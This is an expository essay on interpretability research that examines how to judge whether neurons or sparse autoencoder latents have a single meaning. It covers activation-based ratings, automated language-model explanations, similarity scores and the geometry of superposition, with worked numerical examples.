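The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A zero meant Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron stood for.

A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance or to one person's taste, although it is not ideal that the only rater was also an author. The score measures the unit's effect on the output as well as the coherence of its inputs. Without the points for output, a unit could score at most 11, so a typical latent must have earned at least one of them. The ratings are good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but we can't tell from them how the two would compare on inputs alone.

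### Strong and weak activations

Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole activation range because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only the inputs that activate them most. Latents have a milder version of the same problem, because the examples fitted the interpretation better at stronger activations.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples from a model that sorts news stories. One latent activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict more broadly, such as a decision to send troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another responds most to the Space Shuttle and weakly to the word "Enterprise" in a story about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a latent in a vision model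 whose strongest activations are on polar bears and ice and whose weaker ones include sports and food.

These latents probably need different explanations. The first could have a single general meaning, international conflict, with nuclear weapons as the most extreme case. The "Enterprise" activation looks like a mistake caused by the shared name, but we would need an account of what counts as a mistake to explain why it isn't a second meaning. Polar bears, sports and food have no obvious connection, so the third latent may be polysemantic in a way that its top examples don't show.

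One could ignore weak activations. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong ones matter more because, in their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text, even though most of the tokens that activate it weakly are not Arabic. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for deeper models. It also uses the latent's effect on the output to decide which inputs count towards its meaning, so the meaning no longer depends on inputs alone.

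### The same unit on different datasets

Strong activations can mislead too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions that activated it most, out of about 164,000 from Quora, all asked about the meaning of a song, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles. But the top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, such as a bomber being rammed on 15 September 1940, and the top sentences from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

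To find out how common this was, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained a unit's top examples or had been drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons but only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

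Another result casts doubt on the idea that neuron 221 has three meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues also chose random directions in the layer's activation space and collected the top sentences for each. Both annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of these sets. The top examples for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to think that a random direction stands for something.

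"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and so resemble each other. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and share a different topic. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, and they differed in how many patterns they saw. One found 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

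Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs. They shuffled the weights of their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", while most of the others made little sense. The single-token latents had very coherent sets of inputs, but that coherence came from the text rather than from anything the network had learned. A coherent set of inputs therefore does not show that a unit has a meaning for the network, let alone exactly one. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which would have revealed the problem with the song-title interpretation but not with the "span" latent.

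### Scoring similarity automatically

A large SAE has too many latents for people to rate, and most contents have no simple test like the one for Arabic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that needs neither raters nor labels. It uses a second network to measure how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another.

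This second network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow. The similarity of two images, $s_{nm}$, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The unit's activations are rescaled so that its lowest activation on any image becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the MonoSemanticity score is

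$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

This is the average similarity of all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit.

Suppose a unit's activation is 8 on each of two cat images, 4 on an image of a car and 0 on an image of a beach. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, these activations are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Let the similarity between the two cat images be 0.8 and that between either cat image and the car image be 0.1.

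| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 and cat 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Cat 1 and car | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cat 2 and car | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Any image and beach | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 2 | | 0.90 |

The score is 0.90 / 2 = 0.45. The score would be 0.8 if the unit ignored the car and 0.33 if it responded to the car as strongly as to the cats. Weak activations lower the score less than strong ones do.

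Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using the DINOv2 encoder to measure how similar images were. In each layer they examined, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01, while the best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. They also showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set had images that were more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6 per cent for pairs of units with nearly equal scores to 100 per cent for pairs with the largest difference in scores. Since people saw only the top images, the study does not show whether the score handles weak activations sensibly.

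The best latents are also atypical. In the 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, latents in CLIP's last layer had average scores between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the SAE. CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.0135 in every layer, with almost no variation. This uniformity suggests that the score was measuring something other than the neurons' meanings. The neurons' activations are seldom near their minimum, so after rescaling, most images have a middling activation and nearly every pair of images counts toward the score, which then comes close to the average similarity of all the images in the dataset. A neuron with a low score is not selective over its whole range, but the images that activate it most strongly might still be coherent.

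Averaging also hides the difference between several meanings and one general meaning. Consider a unit that responds equally to two cats and two cars and to nothing else. Of its six pairs, two have a similarity of 0.8 and four have a similarity of 0.1, so it scores 2.0 / 6 = 0.33. A unit for animals in general that responds equally to a cat, a horse, a parrot and a fish would get the same score if each pair of animals had a similarity of 0.33. The first unit is like the word "bank", which has several meanings, and the second is like "aunt", which has one general meaning. The preprint reports that in an SAE trained on photographs of living things, with latents arranged in groups from broad to specialised, the average score was 0.06 in the broadest group and 0.24 in the most specialised. The broad latents may have had several meanings or may just have been general.

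This matters more if researchers train networks to do well on the score, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did. They found a much faster way to compute it and added it to the training objective of their SAEs. The polar-bear latent then responded mostly to polar bears and other bears, even when it was only weakly active. In the most successful case, the share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 0.152 to 0.723. This training improved the polar-bear latent, but it would also penalize a good latent for animals.

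### Who decides what is similar

The MonoSemanticity score also depends on the encoder used to compute it. When CLIP replaced DINOv2 as the encoder, the average score of CLIP's own neurons rose from 0.0135 to about 0.48, although the neurons and images were the same. Latents still scored higher than neurons, at around 0.6 in the last layer, and scores from the two encoders agreed with people's judgments about equally often. One can therefore compare two units scored with the same encoder, but one can't interpret a score of 0.5 without knowing which encoder produced it.

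Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace the problem to some encoders bunching their arrows together. The average similarity of two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for a model called BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The encoders ranked in the same order by MonoSemanticity score. Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory that we judge two things similar when they share many features and differ in few. It needs no outside encoder.

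The "features" in their version are the SAE's own latents. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents that are active on image $n$, where a latent counts as active if it exceeds its average activation on the training data. The similarity of two images is then

$$T(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

The numerator counts the latents that are active on both images. The other two terms in the denominator count those active on only one image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight these counts. Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1, which gives the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one of the images. If two images of birds both activate latents for wings, beaks and feathers, but one also activates a latent for sky and the other a latent for branches, their similarity is 3/5. A latent's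 Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

The Tversky score narrowed the gaps between models that the bunching had exaggerated. Its correlation with the MonoSemanticity score ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 across 54 combinations of model and SAE, and was mostly above 0.75 when DINOv3 was the encoder. The two scores differed on some individual latents. The Tversky score was 0.12 for a latent that responded to islands and musical instruments, and 0.05 for one that responded to a jumble of animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score was higher for the second latent.

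This approach assumes that inputs with the same content also have similar surroundings, since those surroundings activate the other latents. This is plausible for wings, which usually appear with beaks and feathers. It is less plausible for the colour red, because fire engines, roses and traffic lights have little else in common. A latent for red could therefore score badly despite having one clear content. A latent that responded to both staplers and coffee cups might score well because both tend to be on desks.

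The score also has a minimum above zero. The latent under test is active on both images in every pair, so they always share at least one active latent. With ten active latents per image, the minimum is 1/19, or about 0.05, and with 64 it is 1/127, or about 0.01. Filus and Pokuciński found that one common type of SAE scored much higher when it allowed only ten active latents per image, and some of that difference may come from the higher minimum.

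Using people as judges avoids these technical problems, but people can miss a similarity they don't understand, as with the direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. An encoder trained on photographs would probably fail to capture that similarity too.

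## One meaning as one human description

Researchers who collect the inputs that activate a unit usually want to describe what those inputs have in common. This suggests a second notion, that a unit has one meaning if a single human description fits it. Barez and colleagues build this idea into the word "feature", which they use for any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can understand, so a structure that matches no human concept isn't a feature in their usage.

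To apply this notion, people can either list concepts in advance and check whether the unit matches exactly one of them, or skip the list and look for a short description that predicts when the unit is active.

### Matching a concept from a list

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) generated artificial activations from a list of 128 invented concepts and trained 105 SAEs on those activations. For each latent, they measured how strongly its activation correlated with each concept, then subtracted the second-highest correlation from the highest. A latent whose two highest correlations were 0.9 and 0.1 would have a gap of 0.8, so it clearly follows one concept. A latent whose two highest correlations were both 0.6 would have a gap of zero. The cat-and-car neuron would presumably have a small gap too, if "cat" and "car" were both on the list.

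Researchers know that their list is complete when they use artificial data, but nobody can guarantee this for a real network. The wording of the list also affects the result. If it includes both "dog" and "pet", a perfect dog detector will correlate with both, and its gap will shrink. If it includes "pet" but neither "dog" nor "cat", a unit that responds to dogs and cats will seem to have one meaning. A unit whose content nobody thought to include will match nothing.

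### Having a language model write the description

Free descriptions avoid the fixed list, but people can't write one for every neuron in a large language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to another language model, GPT-4, which described all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Both models are now out of date, but later methods still follow the same procedure, which Zhang and Wang describe in detail:

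1. GPT-4 reads the five excerpts that activate the neuron most, each 64 tokens long. Next to each token is the neuron's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 reads new excerpts without the activations. Using only the explanation, it predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
3. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.

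Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, and more capable explainer models scored higher on average. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

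Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI switched to predicting only whether a given text activates the latent at all. Zhang and Wang estimate that this approach costs about $1,300 for 1.5 million latents, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. EleutherAI also showed the explainer examples from the whole activation range, because explanations based only on the strongest activations were too narrow.

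### How often confident descriptions fail

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To test the first half of the claim, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether they fitted.

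On average, the neurons activated on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their description (sensitivity, in Bricken and colleagues' terms), and only 50 per cent of the passages that activated them fitted it (specificity). One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The explanations had some value, since explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on a measure that combined the two figures. But these were the best of the 307,200 explanations, and a user who relied on them would often be wrong.

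Huang and colleagues explain how a bad explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The first five contain "2000", which the explanation covers. The mistake can show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a proportion $p$ of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

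$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the test misses the error about 99.5 per cent of the time, even though half of what the explanation predicts is false.

Their test counts any activation above zero, so a neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and very weakly to many other things would have low specificity. Some of the failures may be weak activations of the kind that Bricken and colleagues thought mattered less, but this can't explain why the neuron didn't respond to "Thursday".

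Many of the explanations were also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of those in the full set contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether mozzarella or lasagne counts. Another, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", leaves open how the neuron should respond to 1994. Users can't ask what an automatic explanation was supposed to mean, as they could if a person had written it.

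### Descriptions that list several meanings

Zhang and Wang argue that even an accurate description doesn't show that a unit has one meaning. If a unit has five unrelated contents, an explanation that lists all five can predict the unit's activations as well as a one-word explanation predicts those of a unit with one content, so the two units get the same score. Zhang and Wang conclude that such scores measure whether people can express a unit's contents, and that researchers who cite the scores as proof of monosemanticity have not supported their claim.

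The reason is clear from a general formula that Zhang and Wang give for such scores. Let $z$ be a new input, $y_i(z)$ what latent $i$ does on it, $p_e(z)$ the prediction that a judge makes from explanation $e$, and $p_0(z)$ a prediction made without any information. If $s$ is a rule that gives more points for better predictions, the value of the explanation is

$$P_i(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z),\, y_i(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z),\, y_i(z))\big]$$

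where $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over new inputs. The formula compares predictions with activations, and it contains nothing that counts the contents mentioned in $e$.

An explanation can also score too high when it omits one of the things a latent responds to. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of test inputs will probably contain neither. A judge given an explanation that mentions only Socrates will then predict that the latent is never active, and every prediction will be correct.

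Their own test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), is meant to prevent both problems. The explainer has to write one sentence of at most 15 words. The judge, also a language model, reads that sentence and ranks three examples by how strongly the latent should activate on them. The latent's actual activation is high on one example, medium on another and low on the third. The score is the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right, and guessing would give one in six. Every question includes an example with high activation, so the judge can't succeed by always predicting that the latent is inactive.

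The word limit makes listing harder but doesn't prevent it. "Academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text" describes the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found in nine words. The explainer also didn't reliably keep to the limit. The explanations that Zhang and Wang later analysed averaged 22 to 24 words. As with Aristotle's test for words, the rules would also have to exclude lists of unrelated cases.

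### The latents that contribute most

Most studies score a random sample of latents and average the results, so a latent that is hardly ever active counts as much as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang object that someone tracing how a model reached an answer will encounter the second kind far more often. They therefore measure each latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input:

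$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active on a token, with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance on that token is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is the average of its dominance, $\rho_i(x)$, over all inputs. Activation is very unevenly distributed. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8 per cent of the activation on each input.

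Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, ranked the latents in each by mean dominance and sampled equally from each quarter of the ranking. The judge ranked the examples correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65.2 per cent of the SAEs. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance, and it varied by type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy was 61.5 per cent for the most dominant quarter and 69.9 per cent for the least dominant, while two other types showed no significant difference.

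They interpret this as evidence that dominant latents are less monosemantic. By their own argument, though, the scores show only that short descriptions predict these latents less well. A latent might score badly because it has several contents, or because it has one content that is hard to describe or that the judge, a fairly small language model, doesn't understand. The explanations of the worst-scoring dominant latents often mentioned XML tags and other technical markup, which the judge may not have understood.

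The artificial data provide better evidence because they involve no language model. In 71 of the 105 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents had significantly smaller gaps between their best and second-best concepts. This suggests that dominant latents mix contents more, at least for concepts as simple as the invented ones.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one such pair, from an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times. Their descriptions differ,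 but their directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one made the same next word more likely. Counting contents by their descriptions would give two here, even though the latents contribute nearly the same thing to the rest of the model.

### Several descriptions, or stricter ones

A natural response to the listing problem is to write a separate description for each meaning a unit may have. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate a unit, sorts them into five groups of similar texts and has a language model describe each group. It then measures how similar the five descriptions are. If all five are about units of time, for example, the unit is probably monosemantic. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but the descriptions it received under this method included quantities,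 personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts to fit each one and measured how often the unit was more active on these than on ordinary texts. Chance would give 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. But picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage. When the researchers swapped in descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average over all five correct descriptions was also 0.65, so PRISM produces one very good description more reliably than five good ones.

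It did much worse on SAE latents. For latents from Google's Gemma 2 2B, even the best description averaged only 0.54. The measure may partly explain this low score, because it gives no credit for ties and a sparse latent is at zero on many texts. Yet these latents had the most similar descriptions of any units in the study, so the method rated them the most monosemantic. When descriptions barely predict what a unit does, their similarity is weak evidence of how many meanings it has.

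PRISM always produces five descriptions, so it can't be used to count meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number vary. A language model drafts a broad explanation and breaks it into single conditions, and a clustering program groups the similar ones. Another language model then revises a description for each group, using the description's score as feedback. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Like the patterns that Geva and colleagues counted, these groups may be different cases of one general content.

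*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the form of the description. It uses a small artificial language that can refer to an exact string, a word in all its forms or a category such as colours. The language can also specify a context, put elements in order and join alternatives with an "or" symbol. The descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English, usually shorter and more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of the same latent's examples, it produced an identical description 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent and 0 per cent for two methods that use ordinary English.

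In such a language an "or" is at least easy to spot. The researchers give the example of a latent for clothing or the name "Ernest", and they acknowledge that their method doesn't solve polysemanticity. Simply counting the "or"s isn't enough, because the number depends on the vocabulary. The language needs no "or" for colours because it has "colour" as a category. English can describe a unit that responds to uncles without an "or", but Croatian might need one because it has separate words for different kinds of uncle, and the same unit would then seem to have two meanings.

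### The senses of a word

Dictionaries already list the meanings of words, so word senses are a tempting standard for judging whether a feature has one meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAE latents distinguish the senses of one word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in the same sense in half of the pairs and in different senses in the other half. For example, "space" has different senses in "The astronauts walked in outer space" and "the space between his teeth".

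For each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues recorded which latent was most active on the word. An SAE passes if the same latent is most active when the word's senses match and a different latent is most active when they differ. Both conditions are necessary because an SAE with random activations would almost always have different latents most active for different senses, but would fail to have the same latent most active for matching senses.

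Most of the SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small. Larger ones did better until they had about 64 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. SAEs on later layers were better at separating different senses, which suggests that the model determines the sense of a word gradually. The basic type of SAE had better overall results on word senses than newer types designed to copy activations accurately with fewer active latents. A design can therefore improve on the goals of SAE training without getting better at separating meanings.

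The test gives only limited evidence about single latents. A latent could respond to outer space, Korean text and web requests and still pass, because the test checks only one word at a time. A latent that responded to the written word "space" whatever its sense would fail, even though "the word 'space'" is a single content. Minegishi and colleagues also mention that the most active latent may reflect something about the sentence other than the word's meaning.

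The dataset's labels also record one reasonable way of dividing English words into senses. They count "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth" as the same sense. A lexicographer could reasonably separate a clearing from a gap, but an SAE that did so would score lower. Linguists' tests disagree about "dog", and Cruse doubted that "like" has any definite number of senses. An SAE that agrees with the labels is useful to people who divide up English in the same way, but one that disagrees may be following distinctions that the network makes and the dataset's compilers did not.

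### Contents without a name

The best argument for descriptions is that people have to be able to use the results. An auditor who learns that latent 4,012 contributed heavily to a rejected loan application can't use that fact until someone explains what the latent responds to. Other people can also test a description and find it wrong. Boggust and colleagues had 24 AI experts read English or structured descriptions of latents and write phrases that should activate them, along with a near miss that should not. One latent responded to times followed by "p.m.". A participant who read an English description thought it covered any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", whereas everyone who read the structured description included it. Participants scored as well or better with the structured descriptions for nine of the 12 latents. Small differences in wording therefore affect whether people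 understand a latent.

But this is an argument about what people need, and a network may track something for which we have no word. OpenAI noted in its summary that a neuron with a poor explanation might have many contents, or a single one that people don't understand or can't name. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss structures that are hard to put into ordinary language, such as graphs or steps of an algorithm. The score is low in all of these cases, and it would also be low if the explainer had done a bad job.

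That last possibility is a problem for any definition based on scores. Average scores rose when OpenAI used a more capable explainer. If having one meaning were the same as having a high-scoring description, a neuron could go from several meanings to one because someone upgraded GPT-4, even though the neuron hadn't changed. The definition could instead require only that a good description exists, whether or not anyone has found it, but that would still depend on the language. "Base64" is a short description only because programmers invented the format and named it.

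People could coin a word whenever they came to understand a new content, and they could just as easily coin one for cats and the fronts of cars. The cat-and-car neuron would then have a one-word description that predicted its activations well. To reject that word while accepting "base64", we need some other reason to count base64 as one thing and cats and car fronts as two.

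## One meaning as one direction in activation space

On the geometric notion, a unit has one meaning if it lines up with a single direction in activation space along which the network stores some content. Unlike tests that use descriptions, this one doesn't seem to depend on the words people have, because a direction exists whether or not anyone can name what it stands for.

### Activations as sums of directions

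This notion presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the core hypotheses of the field. Elhage and colleagues divide it into two claims: a layer's activations break down into features that people can understand one at a time, and each of these features is a direction. In the version given by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the hypothesis is that

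$$\mathbf{h}(t) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(t)\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

Here $t$ is an input, $\mathbf{h}(t)$ is the layer's list of activations, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction for content $j$. The number $\rho_j(t)$ measures the degree to which content $j$ is present, and for content such as "written in French" it is 1 or 0. If a French text mentions a dog, the layer's activations are roughly the French direction plus the dog direction.

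Elhage and colleagues expect networks to work this way because a neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a content stored along a direction in a single step, with weights that match the direction. Most other ways of storing the content would take several steps to decode. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the content to the activations, to be a sum, so the relation between an image's pixels and whether it shows a dog can be complicated.

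Each entry of $\mathbf{w}_j$ is how much one neuron's activation changes when content $j$ is present. A neuron is therefore monosemantic in the geometric sense if only one of the $\mathbf{w}_j$ has a non-zero entry for it. The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic if the directions for cats and for cars both have non-zero entries for it.

A neuron can fail this test even without superposition, if the directions are tilted relative to the neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for neurons in the image classifier ResNet50 that respond to strange combinations, such as lipstick and wild boars. The neurons are like the grid on a map, where turning the grid changes a town's coordinates but not its location.

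Elhage and colleagues point out that many layers apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' axes special rather than arbitrary and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them, so there is some reason to expect single neurons to have single meanings. Where a network applies no such function, as in the list of numbers that a language model assigns to each word, it makes little sense to interpret single axes.

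### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features and two neurons, whose activations can be negative as well as positive. Suppose the contents are snow, violins and maps, and that their directions are

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{snow}} = (1,\,0), \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{violin}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{map}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

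These three arrows have length one and are 120 degrees apart. The entries for neuron 1 are 1, −½ and −½, so it contributes to all three features, while neuron 2 contributes to two.

To find out how much snow is present, a later neuron can multiply the layer's state by the snow direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. This operation is the dot product. The dot product of the snow direction with itself is 1, but with the violin direction it is

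$$1 \times \left(-\tfrac12\right) + 0 \times \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} = -\tfrac12$$

The other two pairs also give −½. A violin in the input therefore lowers the snow reading by half a unit, and this is the interference between them. ReLU removes interference when only one content is present, because it turns the negative readings into zero:

| Contents present | State of the two neurons | Snow reading | Violin reading | Map reading |
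|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (1, 0) | 1 | −½, becomes 0 | −½, becomes 0 |
| Snow and violins | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1, becomes 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two contents are present, the readings are half what they should be. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the state is the same as for an empty input.

These errors matter little if the contents are rare. If each is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that two or more occur together is

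$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003 \qquad \text{for } p = 0.01$$

or about three inputs in 10,000. The alternative is to give snow and violins a neuron each and ignore maps, which would cause an error on every input with a map, or one in a hundred. Sharing is much better. But if each content were present half the time, two or more would occur together on half of all inputs, and the network would do at least as well to ignore one of them.

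Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. With features as arrows of length one, they divide 1 by the sum of a feature's squared dot products with all the features, including itself. In the triangle, this gives each feature 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension. According to AISafety.info, an educational website, the number of features that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons $n$, roughly as $e^{Cn}$, where the constant $C$ depends on how much overlap one allows. The site adds that networks may not reach this limit in practice, since they have to compute with the features as well as store them.

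The triangle also shows that a neuron can appear to have one meaning when judged by its inputs and several when judged by geometry. Neuron 1 activates most on snow and is negative for violins and maps, so someone who looked at the inputs that activate it most would see only snow and call it monosemantic. But the directions for all three features have a component along it.

Applying the neuron test to directions creates a further problem. The violin and map directions both have a component along the snow direction, so even the snow direction would fail. Black and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for the naive view that directions have single meanings, because directions in superposition can't all be perpendicular. We can count the snow direction as monosemantic only if we test whether a unit coincides with the direction of one content, and treat its responses to other contents as interference.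 This would also explain some weak activations. If the polar-bear latent's response to sports and food is interference, it isn't a second meaning. But we can only apply that explanation if we already know which direction belongs to which content.

### Why neurons come to be shared

The neurons in the triangle are shared because there are too few of them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how training allocates a network's dimensions among a larger number of features. According to a summary in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the best allocation tends to make the less important features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangement also depends on which contents occur together. Their small models tended to use opposite directions for contents that never co-occur, since these have few chances to interfere. Contents that often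 co-occur tended to get perpendicular directions or, if there was no room, neighbouring ones.

Neighbouring directions can be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and then recover lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so when both words were present, "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". The word "Beatles" was too rare for the network to give it much capacity, but in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it, the network recovered it better with its context than alone. This overlap reflects a relation between contents, as polysemy does in language. Contents that share neurons because they rarely occur together are more like the unrelated meanings of "bank".

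Neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough capacity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that random initial weights can cause this. A neuron that happens to start out responding to two contents may keep responding to both. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* adds that noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can have the same effect.

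*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed that networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) can perform equally well but have very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The networks had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, using a layer of 1,024 neurons, which was enough for every feature to have its own. The paper counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature supplied more than 99.9 per cent of its total response when the features appeared one at a time. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of all the features.

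Two networks can therefore do the same task equally well with very different numbers of meanings per neuron, so we can infer little about what a network knows from the fact that one of its neurons is polysemantic.

### How the rest of the layer settles the content

A reader who sees only the word "bank" can't tell which meaning is intended, but "river" or "loan" nearby usually makes it clear. Other neurons in a layer can likewise make clear what one neuron's activation means. In the triangle, an activation of −½ in neuron 1 could mean violins or maps. It means violins if neuron 2 is positive and maps if neuron 2 is negative.

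Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found this arrangement in real language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to use the activations of at most a few neurons to predict whether a given content was present. In early layers, a combination of neurons represented the phrase "social security" much more specifically than any one of them did, since each also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to represent a single content, such as Python code, although they thought the available methods could not establish this conclusively.

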